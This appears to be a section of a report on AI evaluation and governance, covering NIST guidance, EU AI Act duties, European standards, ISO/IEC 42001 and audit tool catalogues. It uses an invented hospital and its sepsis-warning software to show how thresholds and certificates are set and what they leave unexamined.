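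NIST is also cautious about current evaluation methods. The announcement of its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST has issued guidance on the statistics of benchmark results too, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. Better statistics would help evaluators identify chance differences between models. They would not help a hospital that relied on a language model's high marks in a medical exam, because exam questions state the relevant facts clearly and a nurse's notes may not.

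### Duties under the EU AI Act

Unlike a benchmark, a law can require a manufacturer to reach a given score. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, and they cover largely the same topics as the European group's list.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance | The metrics, the thresholds and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
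| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for harmful bias | How representative is sufficient |
| 11: documentation | Prepare technical documents before sale and keep them up to date | Whether the performance they describe is good enough |
| 12: records | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Exactly which events, for most systems |
| 13: transparency | Give users clear instructions, including the system's limits | What a tired nurse can take in |
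| 14: human oversight | Make effective oversight possible | How to show that oversight works |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each, and state the accuracy in the instructions | What level is appropriate |

Article 9 comes closest to filling the gap that critics found in the lists. It requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The sepsis manufacturer could no longer say it had no detection rate to meet, but it could still choose the rate, and the Act would not automatically rule out 50%.

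Unlike in a voluntary procedure, the manufacturer would have to defend its 50% figure to people who can reject it. If the software needs an outside assessment as a medical device, a notified body would examine the figure before sale. Public authorities could examine it afterwards, and providers who break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. An assessor who knew that competing products flagged 80% of cases would have good grounds to say that 50% was not appropriate. The Act could therefore acquire specific thresholds case by case, much as negligence law does, but only if assessors and authorities are strict.

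None of this applies yet, and for sepsis software it probably won't until August 2028. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave final approval to the postponement at the end of June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, rather than too little, and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and merely bought time. This is compatible with the complaint about missing thresholds, because a manufacturer may have to produce hundreds of pages of documents and still not know what detection rate would satisfy an assessor.

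### The European standards

Harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following a standard creates a presumption of compliance with the law only after the Commission has checked that the standard reflects the law.

So far only EN 18286:2026, on quality management, has completed this process. It came out in the summer, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, and the Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported. A manufacturer can use the standard to show that it has procedures for testing its software, but the standard does not set the results those tests should produce.

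A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards closest to Articles 9 to 15 as still under development, including drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The finished standards are unlikely to set a detection rate for sepsis, because they must also cover software that ranks job applicants. They may instead prescribe how to choose and report a metric. A medical body or a standard for that type of device would be more likely to set a rate for sepsis.

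The standards are late, and official sources give different revised deadlines. The European Parliament briefing gives August 2025 and a working paper from the Council of the EU gives August 2026, and both dates have passed. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure, and says the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

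That matters because the committee will make the same kind of value judgements the hospital faced. If a patients' group objected during the enquiry that a draft on bias ignored differences in false alarms, the standard could be in force, with its presumption of compliance, before anyone acted on the objection.

The committee's membership has already led to a complaint. According to a document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, the complainant asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts involved. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A hospital that objects to a threshold in its own contract knows whom to contact, but it is much harder to find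 out who made a choice in a European standard, and why.

Companies that cannot wait often use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its scope includes policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. It is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so a certified organisation is not presumed to comply with the Act.

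The certificate also applies to the organisation, not its products. A certified manufacturer has a process for setting and reviewing a detection rate, but that rate could be 50%. A nurse who saw the certificate in a brochure could easily take it as evidence that the warnings are accurate.

### NIST's build-your-own assessment

In the United States, NIST cannot require anything of the sepsis manufacturer, and its recent work leaves even more to the user. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) announced a draft on 7 August and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and "Athlon" suggests a decathlon because an assessment consists of several "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure.

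The draft has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists. The invented hospital might go through them like this:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The hospital wants fewer deaths from late treatment, without more alarms than its nurses can handle.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses early detection and alarm burden as the things to measure. It plans two events, a run on last year's records and a month's trial on one ward.
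3. **Apply and measure.** Staff carry out both events and record the results.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** The hospital asks what the results support. It might find good evidence for general wards and almost none for cancer patients.

The last stage is the best part of the design because it can reveal that the hospital tested too few cancer patients, which a score alone would not show. Marks notes that such an uncomfortable answer may be exactly what managers need. Starting from the hospital's own aims also avoids tests that are easy to run but irrelevant to the ward.

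Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, considers it a strength that the draft has no standard list of tests. It is a strength for organisations that can design their own, but a small hospital with one data analyst would probably copy somebody else's assessment, perhaps the manufacturer's. A manufacturer that designs its own assessment can leave out the event it expects to fail.

NIST's plans for a formal testing standard are similar. NIST says the standard would provide a general framework with "organization-defined requirements and objectives". Its *Outline* for the standard puts specific methods only in an appendix, partly because some of them are immature. American guidance, like European law, therefore currently leaves the sepsis threshold to the manufacturer and the hospital.

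### What the available tools cover

The OECD keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which includes software, checklists, training courses and certification schemes. Papademas and colleagues analysed all 938 entries in the catalogue as of 17 July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, and far fewer tools dealt with explainability, digital security or the environment. Educational tools were the rarest type.

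The catalogue also includes 24 trust marks, which are seals or certificates for systems or organisations that meet certain criteria. They mostly apply to testing and to monitoring after release, and seldom to planning, design or data collection. If sepsis software were trained on records that included few cancer patients, an assessor could discover its poor results for those patients only after it was built, and the manufacturer would have to collect new data and start again. The marks are mainly aimed at developers, data scientists and managers, and offer little to regulators or the public.

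These findings are less solid than the size of the catalogue suggests. The conclusion about early design is based only on the 24 marks, although the paper's abstract extends it to most tools. Papademas and colleagues also kept the OECD's labels without checking them, so some of the shortage of explainability tools may be due to labelling. A program that explains individual scores could easily be labelled "transparency" instead. Counting tools also gives a one-page checklist the same weight as a large software library, and does not show how many people use either or whether they work.

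An earlier review, *Risky Analysis* (2023) by the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, did assess the quality of 18 tools for governing AI, mostly from governments and international organisations. More than 38% of them recommended or included at least one method that the group considered faulty. One such method was the four-fifths rule from US hiring guidelines, which some tools applied outside hiring and outside the US. The rule can indicate a problem where there is none, as it would if applied to the sepsis software's results for younger patients.

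The others were SHAP and LIME, two popular techniques that estimate how much each piece of data contributed to a score. Researchers have shown that the explanations these techniques produce can be unstable or misleading, so a nurse might see a plausible but wrong reason for a warning. The sample was small, and "faulty" may be too strong for methods that can work when experts use them carefully. But the tools were meant for non-experts, who would have no reason to doubt an official recommendation.

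### Whether partial tests do harm

A common objection to all these tools is that people test what is easy to measure and then neglect the rest. Some evidence supports the first part of this objection. *TrustLLM* dropped accountability and transparency when it moved from principles to tests. Toney-Wails and colleagues found thousands of research papers on reliability and only a few hundred on accountability. Papademas and colleagues suggest that organisations act on the values that are technically and institutionally convenient.

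The evidence for the second half is weaker. A shortage of tests for accountability does not show that tests for fairness caused it, since people might have neglected accountability anyway. The objection is more convincing where money or reputation depends on a score. According to Marks, NIST's draft warns of this as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the hospital paid a bonus for every extra case detected, the manufacturer could lower the alarm setting from 60 to 50. Detection would rise from 80% to 90%, but fewer than one warning in five would be correct.

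Defenders of testing can reply that a partial test is better than none. A hospital that knows only the detection rate is much better off than one that knows nothing, and it would be foolish to refuse the figure because nobody can measure dignity. A second metric can also block an obvious trick. If the contract required a minimum share of warnings to be correct, the lower alarm setting would fail.

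Some of the supposedly unmeasurable items can also be tested, at least in part. To check accountability, the hospital could report a realistic failure to the manufacturer and record how long a named person took to reply and whether anything changed. The test would not cover everything that accountability means, but the hospital would learn more from it than from a policy document.

The reply is right about tests that a hospital uses to find faults. It is less convincing about tests that produce a seal, because people may take the seal to cover things nobody examined. If the manufacturer's brochure reads "certified trustworthy AI", a nurse on the cancer ward might rely on the software more than the evidence justifies, and would have been safer with no certificate. If the brochure instead reports the same test as "flagged 40 of 50 cases among adults on general wards; not tested on cancer patients",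 the nurse has a reason to keep checking.
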